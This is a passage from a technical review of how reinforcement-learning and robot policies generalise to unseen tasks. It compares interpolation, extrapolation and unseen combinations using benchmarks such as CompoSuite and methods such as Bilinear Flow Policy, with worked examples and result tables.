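In the diagonal pattern, every colour always comes with the same object, so a policy can ignore one of the two words and still succeed in training. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, used this to find out which word robot policies ignore. They fine-tuned six pretrained policies on diagonal data in which, for example, stars were blue and cups were red. Then they asked for a blue cup in a scene that contained only a blue star and a red cup. All six followed the colour more often than the object. For π0.5, a widely used pretrained policy, the split was about 79% to 21%. A failure on an unseen combination may therefore only mean that the policy didn't need both parts of the descriptor in training.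 With L and stair patterns, it does need both, because some values appear with more than one partner.

### Which tests are harder

Kirk and co-workers rank the tests from easiest to hardest, partly following earlier work by Ke and others:

1. Interpolating an ordered factor, such as a mass of 6.5 kilograms after training at 5 and 8.
2. Recombining known values of a categorical factor, such as a red cube on a blue plate.
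3. Extrapolating an ordered factor, such as a mass of 12 kilograms.
4. Extrapolating a categorical factor, such as a kind of object that never appeared in training.

They think this ordering is likely but did not measure it. They also think that standard reinforcement learning is unlikely to extrapolate at all without prior knowledge or adaptation. That seems too strong for simple cases, since the CartPole agents of Benjamins and colleagues still worked far outside the training rectangle.

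The ranking also leaves out how a factor affects the task, which can matter a great deal. Gao and colleagues had a real robot put a fork into a container, after training on an L pattern together with a large set of earlier robot data. It succeeded on 8 of 9 unseen combinations of fork type and table texture, but on only 2 of 9 unseen combinations of fork position and table height. Fork position and table height each change how the arm has to move, so a new combination of them may require a grasp that the robot has never made.

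### The number of tasks and the number of shifted factors

According to Kirk and colleagues, training on more tasks makes a held-out test easier, even if the shape of the training set stays the same. More practice on the same tasks helps only up to a point.

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, measured how the number of training tasks affects a much larger policy. They used reinforcement learning to further train π0.5 to pick up objects in simulated homes. Their training sets ranged from 1 to 144 tasks, and each multi-task set had as many objects as scenes per object. This stage of training did not include the test objects, though π0.5's original training may well have included similar ones.

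After training on one task, the policy did worse on unseen objects than it had before that training. With larger training sets, the best method, which used a critic to update the policy, improved success by up to 39 percentage points on unseen objects and up to 58 points on unseen scenes with familiar objects. Fine-tuning the policy on its own successful attempts generalised much less well, so adding training tasks is not enough by itself.

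In a separate experiment, Korniak and co-workers varied objects and scenes one at a time. Training on 16 scenes with a single object hardly improved success on unseen objects. Adding objects, with one scene each, eventually improved success on both unseen objects and unseen scenes. The number of training tasks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which factors varied.

Shifting more factors at once makes a test harder. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of factors from two to five in simulation, success rates fell, even with ten times as many demonstrations. Of their patterns for picking combinations, only the stair still did substantially better than random selection.

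When a task has several factors, a test can also interpolate on one and extrapolate on another. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) scores these mixed cases separately from pure interpolation and pure extrapolation. Other benchmarks leave them out. One task in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) is to keep a pendulum upright. Its length and mass each vary from 0.75 to 1.25 in the moderate range. In the extreme range, each is either between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5, so both factors are always outside the moderate range. A pendulum with a length of 1.4 and a mass of 1 belongs to neither range, and nor do half of all the settings between 0.5 and 1.5. With three factors, as in the half-cheetah task, the share left out is three quarters. A low score on the extreme range does not show which factor caused the failure, or whether it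 took several at once.

### Why levels from random seeds cannot support these tests

Many benchmarks don't let the experimenter set the factors. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 21 use program-generated content, some alongside factors the experimenter can control. In games such as those in Procgen, a random seed alone determines the level.

Levels with neighbouring seed numbers aren't necessarily similar, so a held-out level may be nearly identical to a training level, combine familiar parts in a new way, or have a feature that no training level had. The experimenter can choose only how many seeds to train on. A good score on new seeds is evidence against pure memorisation of levels, but it doesn't show which of the three kinds of generalisation produced it.

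Labelling each generated level with its factor values would help, but this takes considerable work, and changing the generator to accept chosen values often takes more. Kirk and co-workers recommend combining controlled factors with random generation. In MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, an experimenter can specify parts of a level exactly and leave the rest to the generator. This controls the factors under study, while the random parts still provide variety.

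### One word for several tests

The tests called "interpolation" and "extrapolation" differ considerably from paper to paper. Packer and colleagues use "interpolation" for training and testing on the same random range. The test settings are new draws, but no part of the range is missing from training, so a high score shows that the policy can handle the kind of variety it trained on, but not whether it could bridge a gap in that range. Their "extrapolation" score is the geometric mean of three success rates. Two come from policies trained only on the default setting, and the third comes from policies trained on the random range and tested on more extreme settings. The combined score was usually lower than the interpolation score, but because of this mix it is a poor measure of how much varied training helps outside its range.

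*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* uses "interpolation" whenever all the test values are within the training limits. This includes unseen combinations, so a good average score could hide failures on them. Benjamins and colleagues apply the term more broadly, to any context that is at least partly within the training distribution. They reserve "extrapolation" for contexts entirely outside it, so their extrapolation tests are particularly hard.

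Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), by contrast, use the term *combinatorial extrapolation* for predicting the effects of unseen combinations in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*. They study regression, the prediction of a number from several inputs. In their training data only one input is active at a time, such as a single drug, and the task is to predict the effect of combinations. Every input stays within its observed range, so success at this task is not evidence that a model can predict the effects of higher doses than those in the data.

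Their word does draw attention to a real difficulty, which the friction example also has: single-factor data alone don't determine what happens in combination. Šola and colleagues prove that prediction is possible under extra assumptions. In their model, the outcome is

Y = Σ fⱼ(Xⱼ) + Σ gₖ(βₖ·X + hₖ(ε))

The functions fⱼ are the separate effects of the inputs, and the functions gₖ are interactions that depend on weighted sums of inputs. The random noise ε is added inside the interactions, and their total must either always rise or always fall as ε increases. Because the noise shifts the argument of gₖ, the spread of outcomes for one drug gives information about values its dose alone would never reach. A policy network trained in the usual way has no such guarantee.

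Under these definitions, the same three tasks from the friction example get different labels:

| Usage | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions at the start of this section | Unseen combination | Unseen combination | Extrapolation |
| Kirk and colleagues, by the hull | Combinatorial interpolation | Extrapolation | Extrapolation |
| Kirk and colleagues, by their examples | Combinatorial interpolation | Combinatorial interpolation | Extrapolation |
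| *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context* | Interpolation | Interpolation | Mixed |
| Benjamins and colleagues, by their wording | Interpolation | Interpolation | Interpolation |
| Šola and colleagues | Combinatorial extrapolation | Combinatorial extrapolation | Outside the range they study |

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses the terms differently, for states within a single environment. Interpolation means acting well in states that the agent could reach but normally doesn't. Extrapolation means acting well in valid states that it could never reach from its starting position. Neither result is direct evidence of how the agent would perform on a new task.

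### Does everything count as extrapolation?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that the distinction is of little use for modern data. They adopt the hull definition and cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds roughly

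2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points. They found the same pattern in images. When they reduced each image to 10 numbers, between 81% and 95% of test images were inside the hull of the training images, depending on the dataset and how they computed the numbers. With 30 numbers, the share was at most 22%. They conclude that being outside the hull is no sign of poor generalisation, since image classifiers still work well on new images.

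On this view, even Packer and colleagues' "interpolation" could be extrapolation, because the argument applies even when training and test data come from the same distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes this point explicitly: in high dimensions most of the volume is near the boundary, so new draws from the same distribution tend to fall outside the hull. But Packer and colleagues vary only two or three factors and draw new values for each of 15,000 training episodes, so nearly every new draw from the same range falls inside the hull.

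The same reply works for other task families with few factors. How likely a test task is to fall inside the hull depends on the number of dimensions in which the hull is measured, and an experimenter can measure it in the factors rather than in camera images or task embeddings. Balestriero and colleagues' own simulations support part of this. When their data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding further dimensions around it did not change how often new points fell inside the hull.

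Task embeddings are often curved, and a vector for an intermediate task can then lie outside the hull of the trained vectors. Hua and co-workers, for example, placed the vectors for their running speeds on a sphere. A speed of 5.5 m/s is halfway between 5 and 6, but its vector on that sphere must lie outside the hull of the ten trained vectors, because no point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it.

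*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the convex hull becomes useless when there are more dimensions than training points, so even a few factors are too many if there are fewer training tasks. For example, the hull of five training tasks that vary in six physical properties is a flat slice of the factor space with no volume, so almost any new task lies outside it. The range of each factor and the distance to the nearest training task are then more informative.

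Distance from the training data may generally be a better guide than whether a test point is inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied to Balestriero and colleagues by compressing the last hidden layer of image classifiers from 128 numbers to a few. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and most test images were inside the hull in that smaller space. But closeness to the training images predicted correct answers better than being inside the hull did. For policies, closeness does not guarantee success either, since Hua and co-workers' four-legged robot failed at some midpoints between neighbouring training directions.

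## Why interpolation is the weaker test

The argument that interpolation is the weaker test has two premises. First, returns change gradually from task to task, so a policy that does well on its training tasks also does well on nearby tasks, whatever rule it has learned. Second, rules that agree on every training task can disagree by any amount on more distant tasks. If both premises hold, almost any well-trained policy will pass an interpolation test, and passing is weak evidence of how it would do on tasks further away.

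### How far a good training score reaches

A short calculation turns the first premise into a bound. Let V*(c) be the best return that any policy could achieve on task c, and G(π, c) the return that policy π earns there. The difference, V*(c) − G(π, c), is the policy's *regret* on that task, which Benjamins and colleagues call the optimality gap. Now compare a training task c₀ with a new task c at distance d. Suppose that over this distance the best return changes by at most L₁d and the policy's own return by at most L₂d. In the worst case, the best return rises by L₁d while the policy's return falls by L₂d, so

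regret on c ≤ regret on c₀ + (L₁ + L₂)d

Mathematicians call a function with such a limit on its rate of change *Lipschitz continuous*. *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (2021) defines a distance d between tasks and proves that the best return has this property with L₁ = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2023) derives the same property for the return of a given policy if rewards, transitions and the policy's behaviour all change gradually. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a related result for the values of individual actions and uses it to speed up learning on new tasks.

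The bound is useful when the new task is close to a training task and returns change slowly. Suppose a robot has to push a block of mass m so that it accelerates at a given rate a. The task configuration is (m, a), and without friction the correct force is ma. Each episode is a single push, and the reward is minus the error in the force, so the best return is 0 on every task and L₁ is 0. Suppose also that the policy applies the correct force when a = 1 for training masses from 1 to 1.4 and from 1.6 to 2, and that its error never changes by more than 1 per unit of mass. A block of mass 1.5 is 0.1 away from the nearest training task, so the error is at most 0.1, or about 7% of the correct force, whatever the policy has learned about masses between the two ranges.

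In other cases the bound rules out nothing. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so neither can the regret. L₁ in the theorem from *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* is then also 100, so at a distance of 1 the bound is at least 100.

This bound depends only on a test task's distance from the training tasks. If training stops at a mass of 2, a block of mass 2.1 has the same guarantee as the one of mass 1.5. Interpolation is easier because the width of the gap between training tasks limits how far away a test task can be, whereas extrapolation has no such limit.

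A task embedding can make L₂ much larger. Cho and colleagues' version of the bound is for policies that ignore the context, so only the task changes. With an embedding, the policy's behaviour changes too, sometimes abruptly. Hua and co-workers' four-legged robot, for example, ran far off course at some midpoints.

### A wrong rule with a perfect training score

Suppose the robot now trains on an L-shaped set of tasks: masses from 1 to 2 at an acceleration of 1, and accelerations from 1 to 2 at a mass of 1. The rule

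force = m + a − 1

is perfect on all of them, just as friction + gravity − 1 matched the product of friction and gravity in the earlier example. Away from the training tasks, it gives the wrong force:

| Mass | Acceleration | Kind of test | Correct force | m + a − 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | Interpolation, if held out | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Unseen combination | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
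| 2 | 2 | Unseen combination | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | Extrapolation | 16 | 7 | 9 |

The error is (m − 1)(a − 1), so moving twice as far from (1, 1) in both factors makes it four times as large. The wrong rule, m + a − 1, is the straight-line approximation to ma around (1, 1), and this growth in error is typical of such approximations. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) deliberately uses them, taking the rewards and transitions in one training context and their rates of change to extend them in a straight line to nearby contexts. The paper proves that the error in the reward is at most a constant times the squared distance, where the constant depends on how strongly the true reward curves. Close to the training context the error is small, which is why the method works well there and why a test there would hardly reveal the wrong rule.

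An experimenter who estimates L₂ from the training tasks cannot detect this failure with the continuity bound either. The policy's return is 0 on all of those tasks, which suggests that L₂ is 0 and that the policy will be perfect at (2, 2). But L₂ is 1 over the whole square in which mass and acceleration each range from 1 to 2, if distance is measured as the change in mass plus the change in acceleration. The point (2, 2) is at distance 1 from the nearest training task, so the correct bound allows an error of 1, and the policy's actual error there is 1.

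The sum and the product are only two of the rules that fit. For any number k, the rule

force = m + a − 1 + k(m − 1)(a − 1)

has a perfect training return. With k = 0 it is the sum, and with k = 1 it is the correct product. At (4, 4) it gives 7 + 9k, which could be any force at all. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, state the general point: infinitely many rules match the training data and disagree arbitrarily outside it. Training return cannot choose between rules that differ only off the training set, and more episodes on the same tasks don't help. A single extra training task at (2, 2) would rule out every k except 1.

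Some tests separate these rules better than others. An error in k has no effect at (1.5, 1), and its effect at (4, 4) is 36 times its effect at (1.5, 1.5). If a benchmark counted any push within 15% of the correct force as a success, the sum rule would pass at (1.5, 1.5), where it is 11% off, but fail at (2, 2), where it is 25% off.

Robot policies can show the same pattern. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots by imitation to reach goals in one region and tested them in another. Inside the training region, all the policies compared succeeded in 94% to 99% of attempts. On unseen goals, replacing the small network in a standard policy with a transformer reduced success from 30% to 20%.

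### Hidden uncertainty in fully observed tasks

Ghosh and colleagues show that training on only a few tasks also turns a fully observed problem into a partially observed one when the agent faces new tasks, an effect they call *implicit partial observability*. The agent does not know which of the possible environments consistent with its training experience it is in.

Suppose that, given the training tasks, the correct force on the block is equally likely to be ma or m + a − 1. At (2, 2), the first rule gives a force of 4 and the second gives 3. The robot knows the exact mass and acceleration, and both rules are simple, but its input doesn't indicate which one applies. If the penalty is the squared error, following either rule gives an average penalty of 0.5, because the penalty is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. A push of 3.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 in both cases, so the best choice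 is a force that is wrong under either rule.

With several pushes per episode, the robot could do better by measuring the acceleration after the first push and correcting the second. That policy needs memory, although neither case on its own requires any. Training on the L provides no incentive to learn this policy, because both rules give the same force on every training task and the first push is already right. The same problem arose in the image-guessing game described earlier, where the trained policy kept repeating its first wrong label.

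Ghosh and co-workers argue that maximising return on the training tasks is the wrong objective for generalisation, even with perfect optimisation. Their method, LEEP, trains several linked policies on different subsets of the training levels and uses disagreement among them as a proxy for the uncertainty. It generalised better than existing methods on Procgen.

This uncertainty matters only where the possible environments require different actions. When the acceleration is 1, the block requires the same push at every mass between 1 and 2, so an interpolation test there cannot detect the problem. But the problem did appear in Procgen, where the test levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. New levels from a training distribution can therefore be a demanding test if they differ greatly from one another.

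### Exceptions in both directions

Interpolation can be hard when the best behaviour switches abruptly between neighbouring tasks. Suppose the robot has to push its block round a post. The shorter way round is on the right if the post is slightly to the left of the direct path, and on the left if the post is slightly to the right. A policy trained on posts 10 centimetres to either side may average the two movements when the post is in the middle, and so push the block straight into it. The best return hardly changes between these tasks, since either detour would work, so L₁ is small even though the policy's own return falls sharply. The half-cheetah of Hua and co-workers, which in some runs moved on its hands at 1 metre per second, may have had a similar problem.

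However, Cho and colleagues prove that zero-shot generalisation is possible even when the dynamics and rewards do not vary smoothly with the context. For example, if the penalty for each unit of error doubled above a mass of 1.5, the reward function would jump at that point, but the correct force would still be ma.

Extrapolation, for its part, can be easy when the architecture matches the true structure of the problem. A policy of the form

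force = w × m × a

has a single adjustable number, w. One training task at (1, 1) sets it to 1, and the policy is then correct at (4, 4) and everywhere else. It extrapolates because its designer chose multiplication in advance.

Jung and colleagues tested such a choice on harder tasks. One of the policies they compared, EquiDP, has a built-in geometric symmetry, such as the rule that rotating the scene should rotate the robot's movements in the same way. When EquiDP received exact positions from the simulator, it succeeded in every attempt at two versions of a cube-pushing task with targets on the untrained side of a table. A plain policy succeeded in 31% and 49% of attempts. But when the task was to turn a pen and the input came from cameras, EquiDP's success rate on unseen goals was only 14%, against 50% for the plain policy.

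The details of the symmetry also mattered. In a task where a robot hand moved a ball, a different choice of symmetry lowered success on unseen goals from 26% to 6%. In one version of the cube task, placing the camera directly overhead, which suits the symmetry better, raised success on unseen goals from 59% to 80%. Jung and co-workers note that performance on training goals did not reliably indicate which choice was right. With camera input, EquiDP succeeded on 97% of the pen-turning goals inside the training region.

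### Predicting a new task from a known one

The main reply to the argument is that a designer need not know the exact rule to make extrapolation possible, because a weaker assumption about how tasks relate may be enough. Ousherovitch and Wang illustrate this with a cannon. The training data contain shots at launch speeds from 30 to 60, and the task is to predict the trajectory at 65. If a network maps speed directly to trajectory, its predictions level off at the edge of the training range, so the predicted shot falls short.

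The Relational Task Extrapolator starts from a known trajectory, such as the one at 60, called the *anchor*. A second input describes the *transformation* from the anchor to the new task, here an increase of 5. The network learns what such transformations do from pairs of training tasks, such as shots at 50 and 55. At test time, the anchor and the transformation are both familiar and only their combination is new, so the method turns extrapolation into a problem of unseen combinations.

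That step alone does not settle what to predict. For the block, take the task with a mass of 1 and an acceleration of 2 as the anchor, and an increase of 1 in the mass as the transformation:

| | Mass 1 | Mass 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Acceleration 2 | 2 | ? |

In the first row, the extra mass raised the force from 1 to 2. The missing force is 3 if the extra mass adds 1, or 4 if it doubles the force.

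Assuming that the table has *low rank* can determine the missing entry. A table has rank 1 if each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Under this assumption, the missing entry must be 2 × 2 / 1 = 4. If each entry may be a sum of two such products, which allows rank 2, any number can fill the gap. If the true rule were the sum, assuming rank 1 would give the wrong answer.

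With larger tables and enough known entries, higher ranks work as well. Jung and colleagues restate an earlier theorem of this kind. Training has to cover three blocks of a large table, arranged like the three known forces above, and the test is on the fourth. If the table has rank r and the training error is small enough to begin with, then

test error ≤ κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) × training error

Errors are mean squared errors, and M bounds the size of the entries. The factor κ is at least 1 and grows as training covers the relevant parts more thinly, while σ measures how well the first block determines all r products. Because σ² cannot exceed M²/r, the multiplier is at least 65 for rank 1 and more than 65,000 for rank 32. The theorem gives conditions under which extrapolation is possible, but its bound is too loose to guarantee much in practice.

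Ousherovitch and Wang tested their method on predicting curves, which involves no actions or rewards. The network received a few points from each new curve and used them to choose an anchor and a transformation, so the test is few-shot rather than strictly zero-shot. In each family of curves, one parameter was outside its training range during testing. For example, the cubics' parameter ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 in training and from 2.5 to 3.5 in the first test. For regions further out, the method applied a transformation in three or four smaller steps. The table gives mean squared errors for a network that predicts the curve directly and for the relational method.

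| Family of curves | Just outside: direct / relational | Three steps out: direct / relational | Four steps out: direct / relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 120,000 / 733 | 452,000 / 163,000 | 1,090,000 / 494,000 |
| Cubic | 2.86 / 1.53 | 25.72 / 4.83 | 108.63 / 32.26 |
| Exponential | 1.25 / 0.80 | 85.48 / 35.45 | 463.80 / 391.17 |
| Sine wave plus trend | 0.28 / 0.051 | 10.28 / 5.75 | 21.35 / 14.91 |
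| Triangle wave plus trend | 0.46 / 0.048 | 9.69 / 2.05 | 29.22 / 7.33 |

The relational method did better than the direct network in every case, but its errors also grew quickly with distance from the training range. On quadratics, its advantage shrank from a factor of more than 160 just outside that range to about 2 in the furthest region. Ousherovitch and Wang describe its errors in the far regions as between a half and a fifth of the direct network's, but for exponentials four steps out, the error was only 16% lower.

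Giving the direct network the true parameter value made little difference just outside the range. Its error on quadratics was still 118,000, and on cubics it rose to 3.24. A policy that receives a mass or friction value outside its training range could fail in the same way.

Finding the right anchor can be a bottleneck. In another experiment, Ousherovitch and Wang fine-tuned a language model to tell whether a hidden selection of bits contained an odd number of ones. Training used selections of two to five bits, and the test used six. Direct prediction was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the relational method was right 66% of the time. When they supplied the correct five-bit anchor and the position of the extra bit, accuracy rose to 100%.

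### Bilinear Flow Policy

Bilinear Flow Policy applies the idea to robot control. Jung and co-workers trained it on demonstrations rather than rewards, but its tests on unseen goals are strictly zero-shot because the only information it receives about a new goal is the coordinates.

At each decision, the policy retrieves a moment from a training demonstration as the anchor. With camera input, a frozen image network turns the current images and the anchor's images into vectors. The difference between the current input and the anchor is the *residual*. One network turns the residual into r numbers for each action component, and another does the same for the anchor. The policy multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, which builds the low-rank assumption into the architecture.

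There may be several good ways to reach for a mug, and a network that predicts a single action tends to average them, as in the post example. Bilinear Flow Policy therefore uses *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and moves them in small steps until they form an action or a short sequence of actions. The sum of products determines the direction and speed of each step.

The choice of anchor also matters. During training, a scoring network learns which moments at a similar stage of the task make the action easiest to predict. At test time, the policy first looks for a demonstration whose goal differs from the new goal in a way already seen in training, so that the residual is familiar even when the goal is new.

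The next table gives success rates inside the training region and on unseen goals. The plain policy also uses flow matching, but without anchors. Bilinear transduction, an earlier method, multiplies anchor and residual features but predicts a single action and chooses its anchors by a fixed rule.

| Test | Plain policy: inside / unseen | Bilinear transduction: inside / unseen | Bilinear Flow Policy: inside / unseen |
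|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, exact positions | 93% / 43% | 96% / 86% | 98% / 96% |
| Simulation, camera images | 91% / 30% | 96% / 58% | 97% / 79% |
| Real robot, mug onto plate | 86% / 18% | 100% / 45% | 98% / 51% |
| Real robot, pipette into tube | 83% / 18% | 100% / 34% | 97% / 50% |

Inside the training region, the three policies differ by at most 17 percentage points, and by at most 6 in simulation. On unseen goals, they differ by around 50 points in simulation. Testing only inside the training region would have missed most of the difference between them.

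In simulation, the unseen goals lay beside or near the training region, in an area no larger than it. In the pipette task, training used 10 holes of a 32-hole rack and the test used the other 22. Performance declined even over these fairly short distances. In the mug task, failures were more common when the plate was further from the training region, although Bilinear Flow Policy still succeeded further out than the plain policy. Its prediction errors also tended to be larger when the residual was less like those in training.

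With this architecture, results inside the training region did help predict performance on unseen goals. Jung and co-workers compared saved versions of each policy by their error on held-out demonstrations from that region. For Bilinear Flow Policy, the worst fifth by this measure ranked about 48 percentile points lower on unseen goals than the best fifth. The plain policy showed no consistent relationship between the two. Similarly, in the block problem, training return can identify the right rule if every rule available to the policy has the form w × m × a.

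That depends on the assumption being right, which the training data do not ensure. Jung and colleagues write that their methods for choosing anchors and representations make their theorem's conditions plausible but do not guarantee that they hold. With camera images, success on unseen goals ranged from 100% in the simpler version of the cube-pushing task to 48% when the robot had to stack one cube on another.

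## Tests on unseen combinations of known parts

A robot policy may have practised using a certain arm and picking up plates without ever having used that arm to pick up a plate. CompoSuite, a simulated benchmark from 2022, tests such combinations. Each task combines one of four robot arms, one of four objects, one of four obstacles and one of four objectives, which makes 4⁴ = 256 tasks.

The components differ enough that a policy for one seldom works for another. The arms all have seven joints but differ in size, proportions and torque limits. The gripper can take the box from above, but it must hold the upright dumbbell by its bar, and the plate and the large hollow box by an edge. The obstacle is a wall or doorway in front of the object, or a wall in front of the goal, and some tasks have no obstacle. The objectives are to place the object in a bin, push it there, drop it into a trash can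 or put it on a shelf.

*Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) uses a task descriptor of 16 zeros and ones in four groups, with a single 1 in each group. The policy needs this descriptor because the rest of its input gives the positions of the object and the obstacle but not their shapes. For example, the wall and the doorway stand in the same spot but block opposite regions. The labels have no intermediate values to interpolate, so every held-out task is an unseen combination.

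### One network or sixteen modules

CompoSuite's designers compared two kinds of multi-task agent. The plain agent is a single network that receives the descriptor along with the state. The modular agent has 16 small networks, one per component. The descriptor selects four of them, which the agent connects in a chain:

obstacle → object → objective → robot

Each module receives its own part of the state, such as the object's position, and the previous module's output. The robot module outputs the action. All tasks with a plate share the plate module, whichever arm they use. The modules together had about as many weights as the plain network.

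The next table gives zero-shot success rates on held-out tasks. The third column is the average number of training tasks in which a component appeared.

| Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Training tasks per component | Plain | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 of 256 | The rest | 14 | 18% | 8% |
| 224 of 256 | The other 32 | 56 | 41% | 88% |
| 32 of the 64 tasks with one arm, the IIWA | The other 32 | 8 (32 for the arm) | 49% | 12% |
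| 56, only one of them pick-and-place | The other 63 pick-and-place tasks | 1 for pick-and-place | 9% | 1% |

For comparison, agents that each trained on a single task for 10 million steps succeeded about 40% of the time on that task. With 56 training tasks, both multi-task agents did only slightly better in training. With 224 tasks, the modular agent's training success roughly doubled, while the plain agent's did not improve.

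The 88% is impressive, but the training set included many tasks similar to the held-out ones. Each CompoSuite task has 12 neighbours that differ from it in one component. On average, 10.5 of a held-out task's neighbours are in training when there are 224 training tasks, but only 2.6 when there are 56. The modular agent therefore handled unseen combinations well when it had trained on most of the possible combinations, and poorly when it had trained on a small fraction of them.

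### Why a module needs many partners

A module learns only from the tasks that use it. The designers say this is probably why the modular agent failed on the IIWA tasks, where most modules had only about eight tasks to learn from. The plain network adjusts all its weights on every task, so a small training set reduces its performance less.

The way modules communicate is probably a second reason. The plate module passes a list of numbers to the next module, and nothing fixes in advance what those numbers mean. If training includes only one pick-and-place task, the pick-and-place module receives numbers from just one object module and sends its output to just one robot module. Training can then produce an encoding that works for that chain but that the next module in a new chain may not be able to use. A module trained with dozens of partners has to produce output that all of them can use.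 Petangoda and co-workers' separate embeddings for dynamics and goals may have failed in a similar way when each had trained with only one partner.

The plain agent had this problem too. What it had learned about pick-and-place was largely tied to the arm in its single pick-and-place training task. On the 63 held-out pick-and-place tasks, it succeeded in 30% of attempts with that arm but only 3% with the other arms. Changing the object or the obstacle mattered less. In both cases, success was 14% with the familiar one and 8% with an unfamiliar one.

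### Did the agents recombine or copy?

An agent could also succeed on a held-out task by treating it as a similar training task. CompoSuite checks for this on each held-out task where the agent had some success. Among the training tasks that differ from the held-out task in one component, it finds the one whose policy works best on the held-out task. If the agent were simply reusing that policy, its success rate and the policy's should rise and fall together across held-out tasks. The two rates were only weakly related, with an R² (the share of the variation in one rate that the other accounts for) of 0.19 for the plain agent and 0.03 for the modular one.

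A low R² is not conclusive, because it can also occur when success rates vary little between tasks. In the other, more direct check, the designers gave agents trained on 224 tasks a descriptor with one wrong component. Performance consistently dropped sharply when the robot, object or objective was wrong, so the agents were using these labels. The drop was especially large for the modular agent, and a wrong robot caused the largest drop.

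A wrong obstacle label had a much smaller effect, particularly on the plain agent, which seems to have learned movements that work for several obstacles. For that agent, a held-out task that differs from a training task only in its obstacle is hardly a new combination. With 224 training tasks, more than 99% of held-out tasks are of this kind. Holding out combinations of arm and objective would test recombination better.

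### The same tasks learned from recordings

In the 2022 experiments, the agents had to discover how to do each task while learning how the components fit together. Many of the failures on held-out tasks could therefore be failures to learn the components rather than failures to combine them. Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2024) provide a way to separate these two causes in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded a million steps of behaviour on each of the 256 tasks, at four levels of skill, so that agents can learn from the recordings instead of by trial and error.

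The expert recordings come from an agent that had reached 90% success on every task, and the medium ones from an agent with 30% success. The "warmstart" recordings come from the early training of one agent per task, with about 1% success. A fourth set contains a sample of everything an agent did during training until it reached 30% success.

Hussing and colleagues trained plain and modular networks on these data with behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, and with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which also uses the recorded rewards to favour actions that led to higher returns. The table gives success on training tasks and then on held-out tasks.

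| Recordings | Plain cloning | Modular cloning | Plain IQL | Modular IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 224 tasks | 87% / 73% | 97% / 88% | 65% / 68% | 90% / 86% |
| Medium, 224 tasks | 24% / 21% | 28% / 22% | 30% / 24% | 47% / 38% |
| Expert on 76 tasks, warmstart on 148 | 29% / 7% | 35% / 17% | 18% / 7% | 30% / 18% |
| Expert, only one task with the IIWA arm | 95% / 2% | 98% / 11% | 70% / 3% | 95% / 18% |
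| Expert, only one pick-and-place task | 88% / 6% | 97% / 13% | 64% / 7% | 93% / 16% |
| Expert, only one task with the hollow box | 92% / 8% | 97% / 25% | 69% / 11% | 97% / 14% |
| Expert, only one task with the wall before the object | 88% / 2% | 99% / 10% | 64% / 2% | 96% / 4% |

In the last four rows, training covered 56 tasks, and every held-out task contained the component that had appeared in only one training task. Modular cloning succeeded on at least 97% of its training tasks in all four cases, but on at most 25% of the held-out tasks. Failure to learn the training tasks therefore cannot be the main reason for the low held-out success. A policy can perform a component almost perfectly in one combination and still fail to use it in others.

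Expert recordings changed which architecture did better. With one pick-and-place task, the plain agent had generalised better than the modular agent in the 2022 experiments, by 9% to 1%. With expert recordings, the modular network did better under both learning methods. The modular agent's earlier disadvantage may have come mostly from half-trained modules.

However, the expert recordings may also favour modular networks. They come from one modular agent trained on all 256 tasks, including those that Hussing and colleagues later held out. Its modules had already learned to work in every combination, so a modular network that copies their behaviour may recombine the parts of that behaviour more easily than it would if each task's expert had been trained separately.

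The mixture of expert and warmstart data is the most realistic case, since a laboratory seldom has equally good data for every task. The 76 expert tasks included all 16 components equally often, so in principle an agent could learn each component from them and apply it everywhere. The mixture contains about as many successful attempts as the medium recordings, yet the plain networks scored 7% on held-out tasks with the mixture, against 21% and 24% with the medium recordings. Hussing and colleagues suggest that these networks learn something like an average of good and bad behaviour. The modular networks did better, at 17% and 18%, but were still far from what the expert tasks should make possible.

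The paper concludes that current methods cannot extract the compositional structure of the tasks. This fits the rows with a single example of a component, but it is too sweeping for the first row, where modular cloning succeeded on 88% of unseen combinations. The same method can also score 10% on this benchmark, depending on which combinations are in training.

### SynPo: policies from pairs of embeddings

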